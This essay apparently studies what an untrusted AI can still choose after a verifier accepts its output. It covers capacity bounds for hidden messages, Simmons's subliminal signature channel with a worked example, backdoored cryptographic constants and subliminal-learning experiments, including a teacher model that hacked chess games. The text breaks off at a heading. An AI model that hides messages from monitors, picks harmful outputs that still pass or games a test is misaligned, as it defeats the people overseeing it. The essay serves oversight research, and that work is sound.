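# What an untrusted AI can still choose after its output passes verification

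## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

Formal verification means writing a requirement in a precise language and having a machine check whether something, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program or a chip design, meets it. For decades it was rare in software because writing a program with its proof took far more work than writing the program alone. Language models are changing that. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave that year's off-the-shelf models thousands of formal requirements and asked for code with a proof attached. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and on 27% of those in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs.

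If a machine can do the checking, it may seem not to matter who or what did the writing. How far that holds depends on what exactly the check establishes, and a few terms help here. The *generator* is the untrusted system that proposes an output, in this case an AI. The *verifier* is the trusted procedure that accepts or rejects the output by checking a stated property, and the *specification* is the exact statement of that property. For a given task, write V(x) = 1 if the verifier accepts the output x, and V(x) = 0 if it rejects x. The *valid set* is then

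S = {x : V(x) = 1},

that is, everything the verifier would accept. A verdict of "accepted" tells people that x lies in S. It gives them no information about why the generator picked this member of S over another. If S has a single member, there was nothing to pick. If it has many, the generator has a *leftover choice*, and the choice can show up in any *unchecked property*, meaning a feature of the output on which the verdict does not depend.

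Real verifiers also reject some good outputs, such as a correct program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow mechanically. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents build proved checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers, accepts this limitation, stating that rejecting a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". Soundness is the guarantee that every output the verifier accepts has the property being checked.

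### Two programs that both sort

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of integers, along with a machine-checkable proof that it does. The specification has two clauses. For every input list l, the program must return a list r in which no number is smaller than the one before it, and r must contain the same numbers as l, each the same number of times.

A generator could answer with merge sort, a standard sorting method, or with merge sort plus a few lines that send a copy of l to a stranger's server. Both programs return the same r for every l. If the verifier's model of a program includes only the input and the returned value, nearly the same proof works for both, and both lie in S. The leak is a *side effect*, a consequence of using the output that the specification neither requires nor forbids. The example is a milder version of one in the online essay *Super intelligent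 AIs that don't require alignment*, where the program sorts the list and also starts a nuclear war. The essay attributes the problem to "slack", which lets the AI choose by its own values when several answers would pass.

The two clauses specify sorting correctly and completely. For any input list l, exactly one output list satisfies both. The specification leaves open which program computes that output, and infinitely many programs do.

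Adding a clause that forbids network access rules out the leaking sorter, and this is easy in a language whose types record every contact with the outside world. But many programs still satisfy the specification, and they differ in how long they take on particular inputs, how much memory they use, what their comments contain and whether a person can follow them. If the programs sort customer records by surname, they can also differ in how they order two customers named Smith. Each new clause rules out more programs, but someone has to think of it first.

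### The case for checking

Verification is appealing because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so a person may have no hope of finding a proof that is quick to check once it exists. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics with a proof verifier of about 300 lines of Python that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A skilled person can read all of that code, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

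Computer scientists were already using this asymmetry to check untrusted software in the 1990s. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner (the "code consumer") publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions that must hold when the foreign code starts and when it returns control. The program's author (the "code producer") supplies the program and a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program itself, the consumer computes a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy, so the consumer checks that the attached proof proves the formula. A program that passes can run at full speed with no further monitoring. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already applied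 the idea to code that runs inside an operating system's kernel, where a stray memory access can crash the machine. By Necula's account, hand-written network packet filters with proofs attached ran ten times faster than equivalent filters under the usual safe interpreter.

The consumer in this scheme has to trust the small proof checker and the soundness of its own policy, but not the producer. Necula observes that if someone tampers with the code or the proof, the two will usually no longer match, and that in the few cases where the altered package still passes, the altered program is also safe.

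A program that has been tampered with and still passes the check is safe, but only in the narrow sense the policy defines. Necula's main example is a function, written by hand in assembly language, that adds up the integers in a list. The entry condition is that a certain register holds a well-formed list, and the exit condition is that the register holds an integer. Any integer satisfies the exit condition, so a function that returns zero for every list would pass. So would one that loops forever, because the theorem behind the scheme constrains the final state only "if the program terminates". The policy is meant to protect the host's memory, and it does. But it doesn't check whether the user would be content with the program a tamperer has substituted.

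Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, and to systems well beyond that. They want the AI to write both the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. They would also apply the requirement to hardware such as drones and DNA synthesisers, which would not operate without a valid proof of compliance. They claim that people can validate such proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that produced them, alignment being the degree to which an AI's goals fit those of the people it works for. They argue that no AI, however clever, can prove something false, so people can use the checked designs whatever the AI that made them is like. A later proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), applies the same pattern to single actions. The agent submits each action with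 a short certificate, which the verifier checks without re-running the agent's computation.

It seems to me beyond dispute that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it only follows that the design is fine to use, whoever wrote it, if the specification covers everything about the design that could hurt anyone.

Tegmark and Omohundro have humans write the specifications, with AI assistance, so that they capture every desirable property in full. Their proposal depends heavily on that completeness. So does the family of similar proposals described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defines them by three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The model has to include the AI system's future effects only insofar as they are relevant to the specification, so it need not include an effect that nobody thought to specify.

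### A valid proof with a threat inside

Paul Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* represents the AI as a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. The genie sits in a bottle and can reach the world only through a filter, which lets a message out if it solves a problem whose solutions can be checked mechanically. The owner asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and the genie supplies a correct one. Christiano notes that the proof might still contain an encoding of "some terrible threat" that tricks its reader into giving the genie more influence.

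This story is consistent with what Tegmark and Omohundro say about proofs, since the theorem is true and the check worked. The danger comes from the wording, the order of the steps and the choice of lemmas, which the genie was free to arrange and a human would read. A commenter under the post described the danger as correct information with its "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Christiano then proposed a way to take these choices away from the genie, but later added a note that the scheme does not work.

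It is debatable how much we can conclude from the story. It assumes that some text could both sway a careful reader and fit inside a valid proof, and Christiano offers no evidence for that. The assumption needed for programs is much weaker, since a sorting program that leaks data does harm without persuading anyone.

### Three causes of a bad but valid output

A malicious genie is only one way for a harmful member of S to reach people. Call the set of harmful members H.

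In **hostile selection**, the genie's case, the generator searches S for the output that best serves its own aim. The size of H hardly matters, because one harmful output is enough if the generator can find it.

**Indifference** means that the generator produces whatever valid output comes most readily, without regard to properties that nobody asked about. The chance of harm is the share of such outputs that fall in H, which may be tiny or large. Christiano's post raises the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, in which case even a cure picked without malice would be a disaster.

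**Drift under training** changes the generator itself. Training rewards outputs that pass, and often rewards another property too, such as brevity. Over many rounds, this can shift the outputs the generator tends to choose from S towards H, even though nobody, including the AI, is aiming for this.

Different causes of leaks call for different evidence. Suppose an auditor inspects 1,000 accepted programs, drawn at random, and finds no leak. If the generator is indifferent, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of leaks on similar tasks is below about 0.3%. If the generator is hostile, the audit provides very little assurance, because the generator could save its one leaking program for the customer whose data it wants. If the generator is still being trained, the result applies to the version that wrote the audited programs, which may differ from the current one.

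### Broken checkers and wrong specifications

Two other faults also let bad outputs through, and discussions of verified AI output often run them together with the leftover choice.

One problem is a faulty checker, which accepts outputs that do not have the stated property. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that makes it treat an unproved statement as proved, and Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) have similar features. Bursuc and colleagues screened every submission for such tricks, including some they had seen models use during the experiments. They also blocked models from replacing the requirement with one that is trivially true. A better checker would fix these failures, but even a perfect checker would accept the leaking sorter.

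The other fault is a specification that misstates what people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues give an example in which the task was to sort a list and remove duplicates, so that 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123 becomes 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. The formal specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number x exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model returned the empty list, with a valid proof. If the result is empty, no x is in it and no x occurs once in it, so the second requirement holds for every x. The specification accepts any selection of the distinct input numbers, as long as they are in order. For the example input, that allows 64 answers, only one of which the requester wanted.

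Such mistakes are common. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful outputs by hand, they found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function meant to swap the case of a letter. An AI-written specification for it required only that a lowercase letter become any capital letter, and allowed any result for other characters. The verifier accepted this specification, as it would have accepted the specification "true". *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification can suffice to verify one implementation and still fail to rule out wrong ones. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what users mean and what the program does.

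In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of Python tasks, but 94.7% of those accepted samples contained no statement about what the program should return. Dafny had proved little about these programs beyond properties such as termination. In the group's own system, every certificate refers to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified Rust programs failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues treat those failures as a rough proxy for bad specifications, since a failed test does not by itself locate the fault. None of these numbers measures hostile selection, and even a perfect score on all of them would not rule out the leaking sorter.

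In a broad sense of "wanted", the leaking sorter also has a misstated specification, because the customer surely wanted the list kept private. The line between it and the empty-list case is therefore not sharp. One rough test is to show the customer the output and ask whether it does the job described. The empty list fails, but the leaking program does sort. The empty-list case can also be repaired with a correct formal statement of "sort and remove duplicates", which exists and is short. Repairing the leaking sorter's specification would take a formal statement of "and does nothing else that I would mind", which nobody has. Locking the specification against changes by the AI does not help if the text was already wrong or incomplete. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges that freezing a specification protects its integrity but cannot prove its correctness.

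### Which trust goes away

Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme on AI and formal verification, writes that as machines take over the proving, people's trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann agrees with Necula and with Tegmark and Omohundro on this point. But the plan also lists as an open question how much people can get out of AI in this way, and says the answer still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. This implies that checking the output does not make the generator's character irrelevant.

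The disagreement depends on what "trust" refers to. A customer who receives a checked sorting program no longer has to trust that the AI is good at sorting, or honest when it reports that the program sorts. But the customer may still be trusting the AI not to have searched through the programs that sort for one that also does something else. Which kinds of trust a check removes depends on how much freedom S leaves the generator and what the generator could do with it.

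## Measuring the leftover choice in bits

The faulty specification for "sort and remove duplicates" accepted 64 answers to its example input, because each of six numbers could be included or left out. An untrusted model could have hidden a six-bit message in its answer, one bit per number. It couldn't have sent seven bits, because there are 128 seven-bit messages and only 64 accepted answers.

The same counting works for any finite valid set. If |S| is the number of outputs in S, then one output chosen from S carries at most

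log2 |S| bits.

This number is the *capacity* of the leftover choice. To see why nothing can beat it, let M be the message and X the output. Information theory measures how much X reveals about M as

I(M;X) = H(X) − H(X|M).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty in bits about which output will appear, and H(X|M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the message. H(X|M) can't be negative, and H(X) is at most log2 |S|, which it reaches when all members of S are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), which studies how ordinary programs leak secrets, proves the same formula and states that reaching the limit requires the message to determine the output completely and every output to be equally likely.

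### A proof with 40 steps

Suppose a proof has 40 steps that don't depend on each other, followed by a last line that combines them. The mathematics determines every sentence, but the generator can still write the steps in any of 40! orders, about 8 × 10^47, and the verifier accepts them all. The generator picks the first step from 40 candidates (5.3 bits), the second from 39 (slightly less) and so on, for a total of log2(40!), or about 159 bits. That is enough to encode a 128-bit encryption key or 19 characters of plain text.

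Most real proofs allow less reordering, since later steps use earlier ones. If the 40 steps form two chains of 20, each with a fixed order, the generator can only choose how to interleave the chains, and the capacity drops to 37 bits. If all 40 steps form a single chain, the capacity from ordering is zero. The generator can usually make other choices too. For example, two equivalent wordings for each step would add 40 bits to any of these figures.

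### Repeated queries

The capacities of separate outputs add, because two outputs from sets S1 and S2 form |S1| × |S2| possible pairs and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A thousand of the freely ordered proofs could carry about 159,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) shows that limits on single messages still add up when the sender adapts each message to the ones before. Refusals also add capacity. If a generator can pretend to have failed, it has two options per query, or one bit, even when S has a single member.

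Leakage is much slower if the generator's only freedom is to stop answering permanently. After 1,000 rounds there are 1,001 possible histories, or about 10 bits, whereas a free yes or no in every round would give 1,000 bits. Mestel (2019) proved in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that, for deterministic systems with finitely many internal states, the information leaked grows either with the logarithm of the number of rounds or in proportion to it, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. Mestel calls logarithmic growth "safe" and proportional growth "dangerous". These labels are suitable when the concern is a stolen database, but less so when ten bits are enough to do damage.

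### Counting identical behaviour once

For programs, |S| is usually infinite, because a program can contain comments of any length. A limit on file size caps the choice at the number of bits the file can hold, but this bound is crude. It allows 80,000 bits for a 10-kilobyte program, and most of those never reach anyone if nobody reads the code.

If users can only submit lists and see the results, they can't distinguish two programs that return the same results for every list, so the generator conveys nothing by choosing one over the other. The capacity is therefore log2 K, where K is the number of classes when the members of S are grouped by identical behaviour. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves this for observers who choose each query based on earlier answers. A program that sorts integers has exactly one correct result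 for each list, so K = 1 and the capacity is zero, however many source files would pass.

Customer records sorted by surname can have more than one correct order. Five Smiths can appear in 120 orders, so one sorted list can carry almost 7 bits. For a program, the count must cover every input it will receive. A program that is checked once and then sorts 100 lists with two Smiths each could reveal 100 bits that its author built into it.

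Whether two outputs count as identical depends on what observers can see. If they can time the program, a fast sorting method and a slow one count as different. If mathematicians will read a proof, its wording matters too, and the 159 bits remain. People can reduce the number of bits by putting a fixed filter between the generator and the outside, because processing a message without access to its source can never add information about that source. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this rule, the data-processing inequality, to limit what a manipulated language model can leak through a restricted set of messages.

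### Distance from a neutral choice

Capacity describes the worst case, and the amount that leaks may be far smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check, which answers yes or no and so has a capacity of one bit. But if the password is a random string of 64 bits, a guess is almost certain to fail, and the answer leaks only about 3.5 × 10^−18 bits on average.

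One way to measure how much of its freedom a generator uses is to compare it with a neutral source. Let P(x) be the probability that the generator picks the valid output x, and Q(x) the probability that a source with no agenda would pick it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)],

with the sum running over S. It is zero if the two distributions agree. If Q gives every member of S the same probability, the divergence is at most log2 |S|, and it reaches that value when the generator always picks the same output.

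If the divergence D is at most d bits for every message the generator might send, then an output carries at most d bits on average. This bound can fail if D is estimated from outputs pooled across messages. Suppose a generator encrypts its messages and writes them into the order of the 40 steps. Encrypted text looks random, so an auditor who pools many proofs will find every order equally common and estimate a divergence of zero, even though each proof carries as much of the message as the order can hold. P should therefore be the distribution of outputs given everything the generator knows. If the generator uses no outside randomness, that distribution puts all its weight on one output, and the bound is no better than log2 |S|.

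The divergence also limits harm, but loosely. Suppose that the neutral source produces a harmful output with probability q. A generator with divergence D can raise this probability to at most

(D + 1) / log2(1/q).

For q of one in a million and D of one bit, the formula gives 10%, while the exact maximum chance of a harmful output is 6.8%. A generator reaches that maximum by copying the neutral source 93% of the time and otherwise picking something harmful. Another generator might draw 1,000 outputs from the neutral source and submit the one it ranks highest. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence of this procedure with n draws is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, which is 8.5 bits for 1,000 draws. Even if this generator ranks harmful outputs highest, it finds one in only 0.1% of cases. So a generator with a much smaller divergence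 can be far more likely to submit a harmful output.

KL is an average, so a generator can keep it low by misbehaving only rarely. Rare misbehaviour is enough to do serious harm if some valid outputs are vastly worse than others. A related problem exists in training, where developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 analysis of that practice, found that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed (rare but enormous), a model can stay close to the reference in KL and collect high reward without being any more useful. Bounding the reward prevents this failure in training.

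A stricter measure is the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) over all outputs. If no output is more than t times as likely under P as under the neutral source Q, the expected harm under P is at most t times that under Q. The online essay *when to use quantilization* restates theorems by Jessica Taylor that rely on this ratio. It notes that a strategy lacks this protection if it puts much more weight on any one action than the neutral source does, because that action might carry all the hidden loss.

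Both measures need a Q, and it is often unclear which Q would be neutral. A Q that makes every program under 10 kilobytes equally likely, for example, mostly produces programs padded with junk. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) consider the problem circular for text written by language models. (Steganography is the hiding of messages in innocent-looking ones.) Learning what harmless reasoning looks like requires examples known to contain no hidden message, but Q was meant to help identify such examples.

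### Information sent and effect achieved

For messages, a small capacity gives protection. Mestel describes the "miracle" theorem, which implies that seeing an output with a capacity of C bits multiplies the expected payoff of a receiver's best guess by at most 2^C, whatever the receiver is guessing and however the payoffs are set. Six bits could raise a thief's chance of guessing a 128-bit key from 2^−128 to 2^−122, which is still too small to be useful.

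The theorem is about guessing, but a design can affect the world without anyone guessing anything. Suppose a specification lets a program use either of two standard sources of random numbers, and the AI writing the program knows of a flaw that makes one of them predictable. Choosing that source takes a single bit and exposes every encryption key the program makes. The choice may look as routine as picking between two ordinary databases for a research plan.

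Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that is closer to effect in the 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good, by its lights, as the one it reached. The agent's *optimization power* in bits is

log2 (number of all outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached).

Bits can also measure how selective a choice is. Reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits, and reaching any outcome in the better half takes one. A generator that picks its favourite member of S exerts up to log2 |S| bits of selection over S, which is the same number as the capacity.

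Even this number doesn't measure the stakes. In Yudkowsky's own example, one bit sets a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. A comment in the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* gives the opposite case. If solutions score between 0 and 1, and half of them score at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach that half, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

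The number of bits limits how far the generator can raise the risk above chance. A fair coin would have picked the flawed source of random numbers half the time, so the generator's one bit only doubled the risk. If one valid design in a million is harmful, singling out a harmful one takes about 20 bits. A cap of a few bits therefore helps a lot when nearly all valid outputs are harmless, but very little when a large share of them are dangerous. Anyone relying on such a cap needs to know roughly what share of S is harmful, which is hard to estimate for properties that nobody thought to specify.

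### What else the generator needs

A hidden message has no effect without a receiver who can read it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message in French, which may be full of information but is useless to someone who only understands English. The receiver must know the code or be able to work it out, and must also be able to act on the message.

A harmful design needs no receiver, but the generator has to predict what each option will cause. A generator that didn't know about the flawed random numbers could only have picked them by luck. The online essay *Side-channels* argues that developers can keep an AI ignorant in this way by training it only on data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different minds, such as games of Go played against itself. They would also run it as a deterministic computation without clocks or network access. Commenters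 replied that rounding errors can reveal the type of processor, and that hardware faults might serve as a clock. The essay's author conceded that no hardware is perfect, but cited measured memory error rates of at most 20 per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours, so the expected number of errors in the whole run is well under one.

I find the argument fairly convincing for a Go program. It offers little for language models, which learn from enormous collections of human writing that are "not careful", according to the essay.

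### What remains unknown

Counting works best where a formal specification defines exactly which outputs are acceptable. Ordinary prose has no agreed set S, because nobody can list every paragraph that has the same meaning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats the limits of hidden communication as an open problem. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda, AISI invites work on theoretical bounds for what an AI can encode in natural language, and on whether such bounds exist for countermeasures such as paraphrasing and monitoring.

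It is also unclear how much of the theoretical capacity real models could use. According to AISI, cryptographically strong methods of hiding messages usually require much deeper circuits than a language model has for its internal computation, so it isn't known whether a network could learn them or whether training would reward it for doing so. Investigators trying to detect hidden messages might occasionally get a model to translate suspicious reasoning into plain language, but many of these translations could be false alarms, and AISI says reliable ways of filtering them out have yet to be found.

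## Information hidden in valid outputs

A generator needs a method to exploit a large capacity. Cryptographers have had such methods since 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). In the paper's scenario, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. Their letters must carry the plan and still pass his inspection.

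### Simmons's hidden channel

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how a sender can hide one extra bit in a report that the host reads and approves. The practical setting was arms control, where engineers were designing systems to verify a ban on nuclear tests. A sender inside a host country would report to a receiver outside it. The receiver wanted assurance that nobody had forged the reports, and the host wanted to read them to be sure they contained only what both sides had agreed. In Simmons's scheme, the sender has two secret encryption keys, and a report encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The host decrypts the report, finds the agreed text and lets it through. The receiver, who knows both secret keys, works out which one the sender used and reads the first as 0 and the second as 1.

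The host's check worked, and the text contains nothing extra. The sender conveyed the bit by choosing between two valid ciphers. More generally, a sender and a receiver can divide any set of valid outputs into groups and give each group a meaning. The sender then picks an output from the group whose meaning it wants to convey. The verifier accepts outputs from every group, so its verdict never reveals the message.

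Digital signatures offer many more than two options. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check. In one scheme that Simmons analyses, the public information is a prime p, a number ω whose powers run through everything from 1 to p − 1, and k = ω^u, where u is the signer's secret key. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r that shares no factor with p − 1, computes x = ω^r, and solves

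m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and the verifier accepts it if ω^m = k^x · x^y (mod p). This always holds for an honest signature, because the right-hand side is ω raised to the power ux + ry.

The verdict is the same for every permitted r, so the signer can use a secret message m* in place of the random number. A receiver who knows u gets it back by solving the signing equation for r:

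m* = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1),

provided that y has an inverse. Take p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 3, which gives k = 10. To sign m = 8 while sending a secret 7, the signer computes x = 17 and y = 19. Both sides of the verifier's equation equal 16, so the signature passes. The receiver calculates (8 − 3 · 17)/19 modulo 22 and finds 7. An honest signer could have drawn the same 7 by chance.

With realistic values of p, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons argues that for an outsider, noticing the channel is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. But the receiver must have u, the signing key, and could use it to forge the signer's signature. The scheme therefore requires an accomplice whom the signer trusts and has already met.

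### Constants that meet every public criterion

A hidden choice can also cause harm later, when other people rely on it. For example, cryptographic standards contain many numbers that someone had to pick, and most users never ask why those were chosen.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a real example of the predictable random-number source described earlier. NIST, the American standards agency, published it in 2006 as an approved way to generate random numbers. It uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself repeatedly multiplies it by a whole number, and recovering that number from the original point and the result is believed to be infeasible. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. In each round, the generator starts with a secret number s, outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, and uses the first coordinate of sP as the next s.

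Suppose whoever picked the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can rebuild sQ from a single output by trying out the few missing bits, then multiply by d to get d · sQ = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Anyone else would have to find d from P and Q, a problem that nobody is thought able to solve, so they can't tell from the points whether someone already knows d. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has proved in public that the designers kept such a d, though *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) cites an analysis titled "Dual EC: a standardized back door".

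Designers try to allay this kind of suspicion by taking constants from innocent-looking sources, such as the square root of 2 or the digits of 1/π. Cryptographers call these "nothing up my sleeve" numbers. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), also known as BADA55, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues examined how much protection they give. The paper is written as mock advice to a saboteur called Jerry, who publishes a curve E, a point P and some supporting data D. Users run a public acceptability test A, and adopt the curve if A(E, P, D) = 1. Jerry secretly knows an attack that works on a fraction ε of the curves that pass. He needs roughly 1/ε acceptable curves to choose from, so his success depends on how many the public would accept.

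Bernstein and colleagues found that plausible variations on the procedure behind the Brainpool curves, a 2005 elliptic-curve standard, yield millions of curves. Variations on a Microsoft procedure yield hundreds of thousands. An attacker who chooses the procedure could therefore exploit a weakness that affects one curve in a million under the first set of criteria, or one in 100,000 under the second. Part of this freedom comes from the choice of innocent-looking constants. The Brainpool model allows only 17 of them and their reciprocals, and one of the example curves uses cos(1). In a follow-up, the cryptographer Aumasson generated close to two million such constants.

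The paper measures how much freedom remains in choosing a curve after every public criterion is met. The researchers had no secret attack, so they searched for curves with arbitrary rare properties as stand-ins for a weakness. The paper does not show that anyone has sabotaged a curve. Its result also makes a stated reason for a choice less reassuring. An AI may truthfully say that it took a constant from cos(1), but dozens of equally respectable constants were available.

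### A preference for owls

Simmons's signer and Jerry both intend to cheat, but the sender in the closest experiment on language models did not. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described that experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in April 2026.

The experiment begins with two copies of one model. The first copy, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls", and the experimenters ask it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical request, which gives five numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each. A filter removes any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The second copy, the student, then trains on the remaining requests and answers but never sees the instruction about owls. After training, the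 experimenters ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The filter is a verifier with a simple specification, and it leaves almost 100 bits of choice in every ten-number answer. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news agency report on the *Nature* paper, students of the owl-loving teacher named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite animal. The second group serves as a control because training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers somewhat. The experimenters used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and saw marked increases across ten animals and trees.

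The experimenters also tried teachers with harmful tendencies. Students trained on these teachers' numbers went on to encourage crime and violence, even after a stricter filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* that traits also transferred through pieces of code and worked solutions to simple maths problems. It adds that a model did not pick up the trait when it only read the teacher's outputs without training on them.

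In the original experiments, the trait passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. The paper offers a theoretical reason, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*: under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small vector d. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of plain gradient training on the squared error changes the student's weights by cJᵀJd, for some positive number c. The dot product of this change with d is

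d · (cJᵀJd) = c‖Jd‖² ≥ 0,

so the step never leads away from the teacher. The prompts can be about anything, since the argument makes no use of their meaning. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the inequality no longer follows. Even with a shared start, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to start liking owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait in the models' internal activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to these activations, pushes a model's behaviour in some direction. They computed the average shift that the animal instruction causes in the teacher's activations and found that training on the filtered numbers shifted the student's in a similar direction. Students of a neutral teacher hardly shifted in that direction.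 Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. One model's steering vectors did not reliably fit another model's number lists, which would explain the failures to transmit the trait between model families.

### How robust the transfer is

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about whether the effect is just an artifact of one training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. LoRA saves compute by training a small added adapter, whose size is called its rank, instead of the model's own weights. They found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was too fragile to be a stable channel.

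Feng and colleagues dispute this reading. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and the effect then grew steadily as the adapter became smaller. With about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. More data also strengthened the transfer, as did penalties that keep a student close to its original weights. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small model with no adapter. So the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, although LoRA makes it much stronger. The results also count against trying to prevent transfer by limiting how far training can change a model, since those limits made it stronger.

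The teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model either. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students under varying conditions and counted how many became more likely to name the target animal than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. That share is higher than chance would produce. The gains were rarely large enough to matter, though the largest was 61 points.

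In the early experiments, teachers passed on simple preferences that a one-line instruction could also have produced. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They trained one teacher to count letters in phrases. A student trained on this teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 44% accuracy at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 27%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. A third teacher cheated at computer chess by hacking the game. Its students tried to hack in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of control teachers.

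In the French and chess experiments, the students trained not just on the finished number lists but also on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely continuations at each point. People who receive a proof or program from a generator normally get only the text, which contains much less information about the model that wrote it. But the letter-counting students learned from text alone, as did students in a second French experiment, for which Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million number lists.

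The channel is unreliable for sending a particular message. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested teacher models with favourite colours and found that a student model can pick up a stronger preference for a related colour than for the teacher's favourite.

Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, in which the teacher only picks training examples from an existing collection rather than writing them. Each example consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The method keeps the examples where an instruction such as "You love owls" most increases the teacher's preference for the better response. A student trained on them can acquire the bias in that instruction. Inspecting each example separately would help little, because the bias lies in which ones the teacher selected.

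This matters for verified outputs because people may train models on them. Feng and colleagues note that language models already write training data for other models, and proofs or programs that have passed a verifier are attractive for this use.

### Could the gate read the message too?

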